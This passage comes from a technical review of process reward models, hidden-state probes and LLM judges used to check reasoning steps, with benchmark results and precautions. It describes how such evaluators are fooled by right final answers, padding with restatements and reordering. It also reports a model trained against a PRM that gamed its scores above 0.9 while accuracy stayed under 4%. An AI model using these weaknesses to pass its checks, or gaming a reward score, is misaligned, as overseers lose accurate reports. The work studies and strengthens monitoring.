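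| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, best simpler method | AUROC, graph | False-alarm rate, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

On GSM8K, about 8% of the flags at that threshold would be right, barely more than from flagging steps at random.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test a PRM, but the GSM8K results from Ni and colleagues allow a rough comparison, since about 6% of those steps were wrong too. The graph method's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.14, while the uncertainty head scored 0.67 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 0.70. Different generators and judges probably account for some of the gap. The graph method's test may also have been harder because it left out the steps after an error.

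The method can also help explain an error. In $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$, Llama multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the second 7. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active multiplication feature, set it to zero and ran the step again. Llama then added first and got the right answer. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature. These two cases show that a feature can contribute to an error, but not how often changing one would correct it.

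This method is not lightweight, since training the transcoders took 32 high-end processors and every reasoning step needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool, and it takes too much computation to justify using it as a monitor.

### Difficulty, topic and coherence

Like entropy, a probe could beat random guessing on a mixed set of problems by measuring only their difficulty, without locating any defective step. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that probes can read difficulty directly from hidden states, and that most studies that found hidden states predicted right answers did not control for difficulty.

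Zhao and colleagues also built each graph at the end of the previous step, before Llama had written any of the step being judged. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.702 for graphs built after the step. The classifier may have detected a hard problem or a mistake that was already under way, but seeing the step itself did not improve its predictions. On arithmetic, however, waiting until the step was finished raised the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.925.

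Some of the signal in hidden states goes beyond question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Adding hidden states to a baseline that included features of the question raised the AUROC for predicting right answers by only about 0.05. But in comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.74, based on 73 pairs and with an interval from 0.64 to 0.83.

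Ni and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether the head can judge individual steps. Their program built solutions one step at a time, keeping the continuations that the head scored highest. With one of the heads, accuracy on calendar scheduling was 48.0%, compared with 23.5% for single solutions. The program compared continuations of the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't alone explain the gain. On the MATH set, however, accuracy was 86.8%, below the 92.4% for single solutions.

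A probe may also learn the topic or wording of a step. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained simple probes on the average hidden state of each step at every layer. On GSM8K and the true/false expressions, the best probe used layer 0, which represents the tokens before the model has done any computation on them. Such a probe can learn little more than which words a step contains, and its AUROC was at most 0.56.

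A probe may also detect coherence instead of validity. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* cites evidence that when earlier steps contain errors, probes track whether a step is coherent with those steps rather than whether it is correct. Such a probe would pass a step that agrees with S3 and might flag S5. None of the three main studies reports the most direct test, which would compare defective and sound steps within the same path.

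### Other subjects and other generators

HSRM transferred well within mathematics. After training on GSM8K or MATH-500 alone, it stayed close to the 7-billion-parameter PRM on OlympiadBench. The uncertainty heads transferred further, from mathematics to planning and general questions. The graph classifier mostly failed to transfer. Its AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.57 after training on arithmetic and 0.44, which is worse than guessing, after training on true/false expressions. Training on all three tasks together raised it to 0.71.

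Variety in the training data probably explains part of the difference. Ni and colleagues trained one head on 2,000 similar mathematics questions and another on 2,000 varied ones. On planning and general questions, the average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.53 for the first head and 0.58 for the second. None of these probes has been tested on legal or medical reasoning.

A probe has to be trained separately for each generator. Hidden states have 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, and even states of equal length may not represent the same things in the same positions. Li and Zhu trained a new probe for each of three Llama models, and all three probes beat the 55-million-parameter text-reading evaluator, so the method also works for another model family. Ni and colleagues leave adapting a probe to a fine-tuned version of its generator for future work, so developers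 should test the probe again after every update to the generator.

Reading hidden states also requires access to the model's weights, or an operator who exports the states. For a closed generator, the fallback, as with token probabilities, is to run an open model over the text and read that model's hidden states instead. This would lose the main saving, and none of the three studies tested it.

### Labels based on the answer

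A probe learns the standard used to label its training data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that labels for final answers don't directly supervise the step where a reasoning path fails. HSRM is trained only on final-answer labels.

The uncertainty heads are trained on step labels, but the answer affects these labels too. Ni and colleagues showed the judge the reference answer and told it to report errors that would prevent the solver from reaching the correct solution. The error in S3 doesn't prevent that, so a judge that followed this instruction would label the step correct. The test labels came from the same instruction, so a head could miss every error like the one in S3 without lowering its test score.

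The revised instruction for thinking mode covers any explicit logical or computational error and any contradiction of an earlier step. This is closer to what a monitor needs, but it would count S5 as wrong because S5 contradicts S3.

Better labels are harder to obtain for a probe than for a PRM. A PRM can learn from any labelled text, including corrupted copies of sound solutions, but a probe needs the generator's states from when it made its own mistakes. These may differ from its states when it reads a mistake somebody else inserted. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues couldn't use PRM800K and had to label new solutions from Llama. A probe therefore depends more on expert labels for the generator's own steps than on the other label sources in the recipe for a small evaluator.

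## Keeping the final answer and writing style out of the verdict

The final answer can influence an evaluator's verdict on the steps, even if the evaluator was trained on good labels. If the path contains the right answer, or the evaluator derives that answer itself, it may accept reasoning that it would otherwise reject. Confident wording, the position of a step and the length of the path can also change the verdict, though none of them determines whether a step is sound.

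### Right answers with invalid reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of the answer with a dataset called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning). They took sound solutions to grade-school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways, but kept the right answer. The table shows each alteration applied to the four sound steps of the carts path.

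| Alteration | Solutions | Carts example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question no longer gives the second cart's mass, but S4 still divides by 3 |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | The steps come in the order S6, S4, S2, S5 |
| Missing step | 228 | S4 is absent, so S5 gives the energy afterwards without a speed |
| Circular argument | 256 | "The loss is 3 J because only 3 J is consistent with this loss" |

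Two control sets of 861 solutions each show how the same graders behave when the answer and the reasoning are either both right or both wrong. One set contains the original sound solutions, and the other contains solutions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, using a rubric and six examples, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing a flaw.

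| Grader | Sound solutions accepted | Flaws noticed, right answer | Flaws noticed, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | At least 90.5% | 51.6% | At least 97.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | At least 90.5% | 83.4% | At least 97.4% |
| 195 people | 83.1% | 74.5% | 80.3% |
| Three PRMs and Jev | 79.3–89.8% | 41.6–67.8% | 69.5–93.8% |

Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine reasoning models, and the older o1 did worst, at 25.2%. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, so they could do the mathematics. Jev, a model built for making judgements, grades the solution as a whole.

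The comparison overstates how well people did relative to the models. People rejected 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no reasoning model rejected more than 9.5%, and a stricter grader catches more flaws simply by rejecting more solutions. People also judged only grade-school problems, while the models' figures include competition problems, on which the models did worse.

The wrong-answer solutions also differ from the VAIR solutions in more than the answer. They contain arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas and misread questions, which may be easier to notice than a missing step. Sun and colleagues ruled out a difference in writing style by having Gemini write 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the originals. Five reasoning models still caught 88.8% to 99.6% of them.

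The kind of flaw probably matters a great deal for the PRMs. Sun and colleagues tracked the lowest step score so far as two of the PRMs scored each solution. In solutions with wrong answers, this minimum fell below 0.5 before the midpoint on average. A PRM that processes the steps in order hasn't reached the final answer by then, so the written answer can't have caused the drop.

### Changing only the answer

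A fairer comparison changes only the final answer. Sun and colleagues did this with four open models. They took the VAIR solutions that each model had wrongly accepted, added 1 to the final answer, and asked the same model for a new verdict.

| Model | Mistaken verdicts that flipped to "incorrect" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% |

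A second version of the test left the text unchanged and replaced the model's hidden states at the answer with those from the altered solution. This flipped between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts. The two tests show that the answer has a large causal effect on the verdict.

They don't show that the models would notice the original flaw if the right answer were not there. Changing the answer adds a new error, because the last line no longer follows from the work above it. A grader that simply missed the first flaw should still reject the new version. In one example, GPT-oss-20B accepted a solution padded with empty "principles", then rejected it after the change because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, not because the argument was empty.

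The models' written reasoning suggests how the answer gains this influence. Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify that reasoning, or a summary when the full text wasn't available. In a substantial share of cases, the grader first solved the problem itself and then compared answers. It often missed the flaw, or noticed something odd and excused it. The classifications are rough, since they matched human classifications in only about three-quarters of 100 cases.

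One solution concerned a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution went from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to 25 miles between the stops without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the gap but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had subtracted without writing it down.

*SVSR* (2026), a study of models that check their own reasoning about images and text, similarly found that models were strongly biased towards confirming an answer when they verified it by solving the problem again. Looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts, although solving again was more accurate overall. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because a verifier that confirms every answer scores well when most answers are right.

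### A probe on the fooled cases

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the grader's hidden states contained information about the flaw that its verdict didn't reflect. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each solution, before the grader had written anything. They used only sound solutions that the grader accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. On new cases of these two kinds, the probe for GPT-oss-20B was right 89% of the time. On flawed solutions that the grader had accepted, the probe's accuracy fell below the 50% expected by chance.

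They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict whether the model would accept the reasoning, rather than whether the reasoning was sound. The model's verdict was correct in every training example, so either prediction would have fit the training data equally well. A probe that had learned to predict the model's verdict would fail on exactly the cases where the model was fooled.

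Training another probe on all three groups removes this problem. The new probe was still close to chance on the fooled cases for GPT-oss-20B, but its performance varied by alteration. The ranges below cover three open models.

| Alteration | Noticed in the verdict | Detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 88.3–100% | 95.8–98.1% |
| Missing premise | 63.0–73.2% | 66.4–78.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 17.2–50.0% | 84.0–92.5% |
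| Missing step | 13.7–41.1% | 56.9–70.0% |

The hidden states therefore distinguish most shuffled solutions from sound ones, even though the models usually accept the shuffled ones. The models may detect the disorder but not count it as a flaw. Or the probe may rely on a superficial clue, such as a last step that doesn't lead to the answer below it. The probe did little better than the verdict at detecting missing premises.

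### Whether the altered solutions are defective

The shuffled and shortened solutions make up 487 of the 1,001 items, and a reasonable grader could accept many of them. Every statement in a shuffled solution may be true, and a reader can put the steps back in order. In the bike example, the distance of 25 miles follows from the question even though the solution skips a subtraction. That solution would probably pass under Zheng and colleagues' rule for ProcessBench, which counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects validity.

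The human results support this objection for missing steps, where people's accuracy was close to chance. If people given the same instructions can't agree with the label, a model's disagreement is weak evidence of bias. The objection is weaker for shuffled steps, because one of the six grading examples is a shuffled solution, with an explanation that it deserves 1 point. A model that gives such a solution 3 points has failed to follow its instructions, whether or not the rule is a good one.

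Some of the circular arguments are debatable too. One solution uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to show that a collection of 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, contains 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure. But amid the jargon, the solution includes the statement that 20 and twice 20 add up to 60, which is a valid check of the answer.

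Missing premises are the clearest test, because a solution that uses a number nobody supplied is defective by any standard in this field. The three open models accepted 27% to 37% of these solutions, a serious failure rate but much lower than their rates for shuffled or missing steps. VAIR also contains no false domain rules like S3, so it can't be used to measure how often a correct final answer leads an evaluator to accept that kind of error.

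Human-labelled errors avoid most of these disputes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports how often PRMs found the error in ProcessBench solutions whose final answer was right. Two of the PRMs had the same underlying model but different training data. One learned from Monte Carlo labels, which depend on whether attempts to complete the solution from a given step reach the right answer, and the other learned from the human labels in PRM800K.

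| Problem set | Monte Carlo: all flawed solutions | Monte Carlo: right answer only | Human labels: all flawed solutions | Human labels: right answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (94 right-answer cases) | 18.9% | 9.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench (161) | 7.4% | 4.3% | 35.7% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH (259) | 4.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 28.2% |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was much worse at finding errors in solutions that reached the right answer than in flawed solutions generally, while the one trained on human labels did about equally well on both. So errors in solutions with right answers are not inherently much harder to find, and an evaluator's dependence on the final answer comes largely from its training. The PRM trained on human labels still missed at least half of the errors in both groups.

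### Four precautions

**The evaluator should score each step without access to later steps.** A PRM that reads in one direction already does this. A language-model judge needs a separate request for each step, containing only the question and the text up to that step. For 20 steps of 50 tokens each, the judge reads 10,500 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, unless the program stores and reuses the computation for earlier steps.

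This prevents an answer at the end from affecting the verdicts on earlier steps. It doesn't help if the generator states its answer early and then justifies it, or if the judge solves the problem before reading the step. It also doesn't correct an evaluator whose training labels depended on the answer.

It also hides later corrections. The prompt in *OPV* (2025), a verifier for long reasoning, instead tells the verifier to consider the entire context and to treat a step as correct if a later revision properly fixes it. The verifier also accepts a whole solution if the conclusions are right and at least one of several approaches is sound. That suits a check of whether the solution ends up sound, but a step monitor should keep the flag on a corrected step and mark the step as withdrawn.

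If a judge has to read the whole path, the program can delete the final answer line and any reference answer from the prompt. When a step contains the answer, as S6 does, the program should hide that step while the judge assesses the others, then have the judge assess it separately.

A capable judge can still work out the missing answer. In the carts path, S5 gives 9 J and 6 J, so hiding S6 conceals very little. We can prompt the judge to name the premises of each step and test the inference before calculating anything itself, but Sun and colleagues' graders often accepted flawed solutions despite detailed instructions. Sun and colleagues tested replacing the answer, not removing it, so their results don't show how much removal would help.

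**Change the answer and count the changed verdicts.** This tests whether the first two precautions have worked. For the carts, the procedure is:

1. Run the evaluator on the original path and record a verdict for each step.
2. Change "3 J is lost" in S6 to "4 J is lost", leave everything else alone and run the evaluator again.
3. Ignore the verdict on S6, which should change because the step is now wrong.
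4. Count the changes in S1 to S5, where nothing has changed.
5. Run the original path a second time to see how many verdicts change by chance.

If the evaluator accepts S1 and S3 in the original but flags them after the change, it had accepted them because the final answer was right. Counting only unchanged steps avoids the problem in Sun and colleagues' version, where the new error could justify the new verdict. The speed in S4 should stay the same because S5 uses it and would otherwise be inconsistent with S4.

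The test can't find every form of dependence. An evaluator that accepts every step would pass because its verdicts never change, so the result is only useful alongside recall. An evaluator that scores each step before seeing later ones will also pass automatically, even if Monte Carlo training has made it more likely to accept errors that don't affect the answer.

A changed verdict shows that the evaluator is inconsistent, but not which verdict was wrong. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in AI agents that judge other agents' work, makes a similar point. Researchers can identify harmful changes when an outside check, such as a test suite, establishes the correct verdict. Without one, they can measure the shift but can't be as sure that it is an error. Here, expert labels on a sample of the steps whose verdicts changed would show which verdicts were wrong.

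An evaluation should report recall and the false-alarm rate separately for paths with right answers and paths with wrong ones. This requires an answer key for the test set, which the evaluator never sees. The separation matters because the Monte Carlo-trained PRM had a much lower detection rate on flawed solutions with right answers than on flawed solutions overall.

Reporting results separately for flawed solutions that reach the right answer reveals a weakness without correcting it. There can also be too few of these solutions to support a conclusion. The grade-school part of ProcessBench contains only seven, so each one changes the result by 14 percentage points.

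The final answer can still affect the verdict through the way a program combines step scores. For four older process reward models (PRMs), the lowest score in a solution fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of responses. A program that judges a solution by its lowest step score would often be judging the answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* attributes this pattern in the scores to developers selecting PRMs by how well they pick right answers. A step monitor should report the answer step separately and exclude it from any summary score for the reasoning.

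### Position and type of step

An evaluator can also be stricter in one part of a path than in another. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared its verdicts with the human labels. The model accepted 83.1% of the steps, while people had marked 91.3% as correct. The paper counts steps that people marked "neutral" as unsound, so counting them as sound would make the model look even stricter.

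The model was stricter on some steps than others. On a held-out sample, its acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points too low for calculation steps and 11.9 points too low for verification steps. It also became stricter towards the end of a path. The correlation between a step's position and its rating error was −0.25, so position accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the errors.

Other evaluators have the opposite bias. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning patterns, found that the Math-Shepherd PRM tended to flag sound steps near the beginning. Developers therefore can't correct for position with a general rule and have to measure the bias of the evaluator they use.

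Murugaboopathy and colleagues use about 1,000 expert-labelled steps to correct an evaluator's biases. For each type of step, they subtract the share that experts accepted from the share that the evaluator accepted. They also calculate the correlation between position and error, then add a plain-language summary of these biases to the evaluator's instructions. One round reduced the overall gap between the two shares from 7.8 points to 0.9 and halved the false alarms.

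Telling the model only that it was too strict overall worked as well as the detailed summary. The correction changed how readily the model accepted steps but didn't improve its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones. It can therefore help an evaluator that is too strict, but not one that fails to recognise the errors.

### Length, order and confident wording

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested whether PRM scores change when a solution's writing changes but its validity doesn't. They used 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems, about half with a deliberately inserted error, and made three kinds of edit: adding sentences that restated earlier results, reordering steps that didn't depend on each other, and adding phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

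Reordering the steps is harmless here, unlike in VAIR, because no step moves ahead of one it depends on. In the carts path, S2 and S3 could swap, but S4 couldn't come before S2.

For each evaluator, the table gives the correlation between the average step score and whether the final answer was right, before and after each edit. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Evaluator | Original | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
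|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.370 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 0.419 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 | 0.385 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3 8B as a judge | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.334 |

Restatements and reordering had a much larger effect than confident wording. Math-Shepherd and Skywork were most sensitive to reordering, while Qwen and DeepSeek were most sensitive to restatements. The RLHFlow PRM had almost no useful signal even before these changes. The general-purpose Llama model was the most stable, but its original correlation was lower than that of four of the five PRMs.

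The reordering figures may overstate the problem. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer had valid reasoning. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but people hadn't checked most of the dataset, so some of the remaining score changes may reflect real defects.

The restatement result depends heavily on averaging. If a path has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the path's average changes by

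$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right).$$

Suppose S1 scores 0.3, S3 scores 0.4 and the other four steps score 0.9. The average is 0.72. Adding three accurate restatements that score 0.95 each would raise it to 0.79, although both defects remain. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, added restatements raised the average by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions. A monitor that flags individual steps avoids this dilution, as long as the added text doesn't change the scores of S1 and S3.

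Judging a path by its lowest score has the opposite weakness, because each extra step is another chance of a false alarm. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B wrongly flags 4.3% of sound steps on PRMBench. If those errors were independent, it would reject about one in five sound five-step solutions. That is close to the 20.7% of sound solutions it rejected in Sun and colleagues' study.

Shihab and colleagues labelled each solution by its final answer rather than the soundness of its steps, so their results don't show how many step verdicts the edits would change. A developer can measure this by making the same edits to expert-labelled paths, then matching each original step with its edited version and counting the changed verdicts, as in the answer-change test. The count should exclude the added restatements.

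### Rewording compared with damaged logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of harmless rewording on a PRM's score with the effect of changes that should lower it. They had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions or their questions, then measured the average change in the score, which runs from 0 to 1. They used the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step's score for Skywork.

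| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

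Rewording barely affected either PRM. This result is compatible with the larger changes in EST-PRM, because rewording a step adds no extra steps to an average. Damaged logic had uneven effects. Adding a false assumption usually changed Qwen's scores substantially, but many of the damaged solutions kept nearly the same score.

Skywork reacts little to false assumptions, probably because its scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and an unused assumption like S3 hardly changes that chance.

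The results for unrelated questions are less clear. The averages suggest that Qwen reacted more strongly, but Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it. When the question was removed, Qwen's score fell by only 0.07 on average, so it seems to score the reasoning mostly on its internal consistency. Such an evaluator could easily miss a step that uses a number that isn't in the question.

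Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. The rewording tests only partly support this, since every version was fluent. A direct test would also include sound steps in clumsy language and defective steps in polished language. If the evaluator flagged the sound but clumsy steps more often than the defective but polished ones, writing style would be affecting its verdicts more than validity.

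Developers should also keep a monitor's scores out of the generator's training, because when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model to maximise PRM scores on competition problems, the scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

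## Measuring how reliable an evaluator is

Most published scores for step evaluators come from a few public test sets. Each set has its own task and scoring formula, so the same score can be good on one set and poor on another.

### The main test sets

Most studies report results on ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues. Newer sets cover material that it leaves out. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains planted errors of specific types. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses recent olympiad problems, 78.5% of them open-ended. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers science and logic.

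| Test set | Size | Source of errors | Source of labels | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | Twelve open models | Mathematicians | Find the first error or declare none |
| PRMBench | 6,216 problems, 83,456 steps | GPT-4o, on request | Known positions, 10% checked by people | Judge every step |
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mathematicians | Judge every step, judge the whole solution, find the first error |
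| LSR-Ben | 3,595 solutions in nine fields | Fifteen models | Graduates and trained annotators | Find the first error or declare none |

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, the share with a defective step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

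The ProcessBench score combines two accuracies. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator names exactly the first wrong step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it passes without a flag. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

An evaluator that is 60% accurate on flawed solutions and 90% accurate on sound ones scores 72%, slightly below the ordinary average of 75%. The difference grows as the two accuracies move apart. An evaluator that passes every solution is 0% accurate on flawed ones and 100% accurate on sound ones, so it scores 0%, while an ordinary average would give it 50%.

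A step monitor needs good recall and a low false-alarm rate on individual steps, and neither accuracy measures these. In the carts path, an evaluator gets no credit for flagging only S3, because S1 is the earlier error, but it gets full credit for flagging S1 even if it would miss S3. To pass 90% of sound six-step solutions, an evaluator needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.7% per step, if false alarms are independent.

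PRMBench tests an evaluator on every step of a solution. To build it, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained one of eight types of error. They also added a ninth class, made up of alternative correct solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged just over 92% of the changes valid, so several percent of the planted errors may be invalid.

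Pisano and Navigli describe the PRMBench score as the mean of two ordinary F1 scores, one for defective steps and one for sound steps. Most steps are sound, so a lenient evaluator still gets a high F1 for sound steps. An evaluator that flags nothing would get 0 for defective steps and about 92 for sound ones, an average of 46. Math-Shepherd's published score is only about one point higher, at 47.0. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 65.5, but the error rates that Agrawal and colleagues report for it imply an F1 of about 39 for defective steps and 92 for sound ones.

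The scores by class are more useful:

| Type of planted error | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 67.3 |
| Rule that is valid only elsewhere | 81.3 | 66.3 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 57.6 |
| Circular argument | 81.7 | 55.1 |
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 49.0 |

S3 belongs in the second row. A redundant step can still be valid, so a step monitor should ignore the last row. PRMBench also draws on the training set of PRM800K. An evaluator trained on those solutions may recognise the originals, so Pisano and Navigli leave such evaluators out of their comparison.

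Hard2Verify tests the task closest to what a monitor does on difficult material. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the share of sound steps accepted and the share of defective steps caught. Pandit and colleagues count a step as defective if it depends on an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient justification, which is partly why 42% of the steps are defective. Recall on this set therefore combines detection of new errors with detection of inherited ones.

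In LSR-Ben, three annotators looked for the first error in each solution and recorded its type. Its science questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and its logic problems come from five existing datasets. Pham and colleagues' GRACE set covers reading tasks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* also lists VisualProcessBench, which has human-labelled errors in reasoning about images, and WebRewardBench, which covers web agents' clicks and form entries.

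### Scores from 2025 and 2026

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024, the open PRMs available to them scored between 26.6 and 42.1. A PRM they trained on human labels scored 56.5, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini scored 87.9. Small PRMs have improved a great deal since then.

The table gives some of the best later results. "Critic" here means a general model that writes out its reasoning before it names a step. All the general models had their thinking mode on. A dash means the studies give no score.

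| Type | Model | Year | Parameters | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first error | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 73.5 | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| Small PRM | Universal-PRM-7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 77.8 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Small PRM | VersaPRM | 2025 | 8 billion | 51.5 | – | 34.1 |
| Large PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 72 billion | 78.3 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
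| Small critic | Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 75.7 | 34.3 | 39.8 |
| Medium critic | gpt-oss-20B | 2025 | 20 billion | – | 45.3 | – |
| Proprietary critic | GPT-5 | 2025 | Undisclosed | – | 69.7 | – |
| Proprietary critic | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Undisclosed | 80.1 | – | 58.9 |
| Proprietary critic | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 | Undisclosed | 84.4 | – | 64.4 |

A 7-billion-parameter PRM scores within a few points of GPT-5.5 on ProcessBench, but the best small PRM gets little more than half of GPT-5.5's score on LSR-Ben. Small PRMs are therefore nearly as good as a frontier model only on material like ProcessBench, and anyone choosing a monitor from ProcessBench results alone would overestimate how well they do on other material.

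Qwen3-8B beats the PRMs of its size on LSR-Ben without special training as an evaluator. Its lead is clear only in thinking mode, and its score falls from 39.8 to 34.5 when that mode is off. *GPRM* (2026) describes an evaluator trained to analyze each step in writing, give a verdict, and use its earlier verdicts as context for the next step. A wrong early verdict could therefore influence all the later ones.

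Small differences between published scores mean little. Llama-3.3-70B scores 58.0 on ProcessBench in the original study, which took a majority vote over eight outputs, and 52.6 in the study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, which averaged three separate runs. Differences in procedure may also help explain why no model in the table matches o1-mini's 2024 score of 87.9.

Some scores also benefit from tuning on the test set. Jia and colleagues chose the thresholds for three rival PRMs on the MATH part of ProcessBench. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used the grade-school part to choose both a threshold and a way of scoring steps for several models. Zheng and colleagues set this precedent. Sun, Zhang and colleagues followed a better practice for LSR-Ben by choosing thresholds on 40 solutions per field that they left out of the test.

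Progress among small PRMs has been slow since early 2025. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a new training method that beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the older model, which had far more step-level training data, still has the best overall result in that comparison.

### Harder problems

As problems get harder, evaluators become less accurate mainly because they miss more errors. *GPRM* reports that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on flawed solutions in ProcessBench fell from 72.5% for grade-school problems to 28.2% for Omni-MATH, while its accuracy on sound solutions fell only from 96.9% to 90.5%.

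The same model scored 2.5 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify. Its two published averages imply that, when judging steps individually, it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught only about 10% of the defective ones. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models generally accepted nearly every step.

In one of the missed errors, a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. Human annotators caught the mistake, but a 36-billion-parameter evaluator accepted the step without mentioning it. Errors like this make the solutions difficult to evaluate because the calculation may be correct even though it doesn't prove the full claim.

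Part of the drop in scores from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify comes from the stricter standard, under which a true claim fails if its justification is inadequate. Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps, so a random guesser would seldom name the exact step with the first error. Pandit and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing scores below 50 on the first-error task as worse than random guessing.

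GPT-5 scored 85.8 at judging individual steps, so a strong enough model can reliably check hard proofs. More thinking also helped, raising gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest, but a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts brought no meaningful gain. It would therefore make more sense for a lightweight monitor to give a suspicious step one long check than many short ones.

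An evaluator's recall depends on the model that generated the reasoning as well as on the problem. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught a larger share of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at these problems, than of those made by the other two. Recall may therefore fall when the operator upgrades the generator, even if the questions stay the same.

### Other subjects

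Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, but on LSR-Ben it scores 34.6 in physics, 22.9 in biology and 3.9 in abductive reasoning (inferring the most likely explanation). Length probably accounts for some of the drop. Solutions average 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench, and more steps give an evaluator more chances to raise a false alarm.

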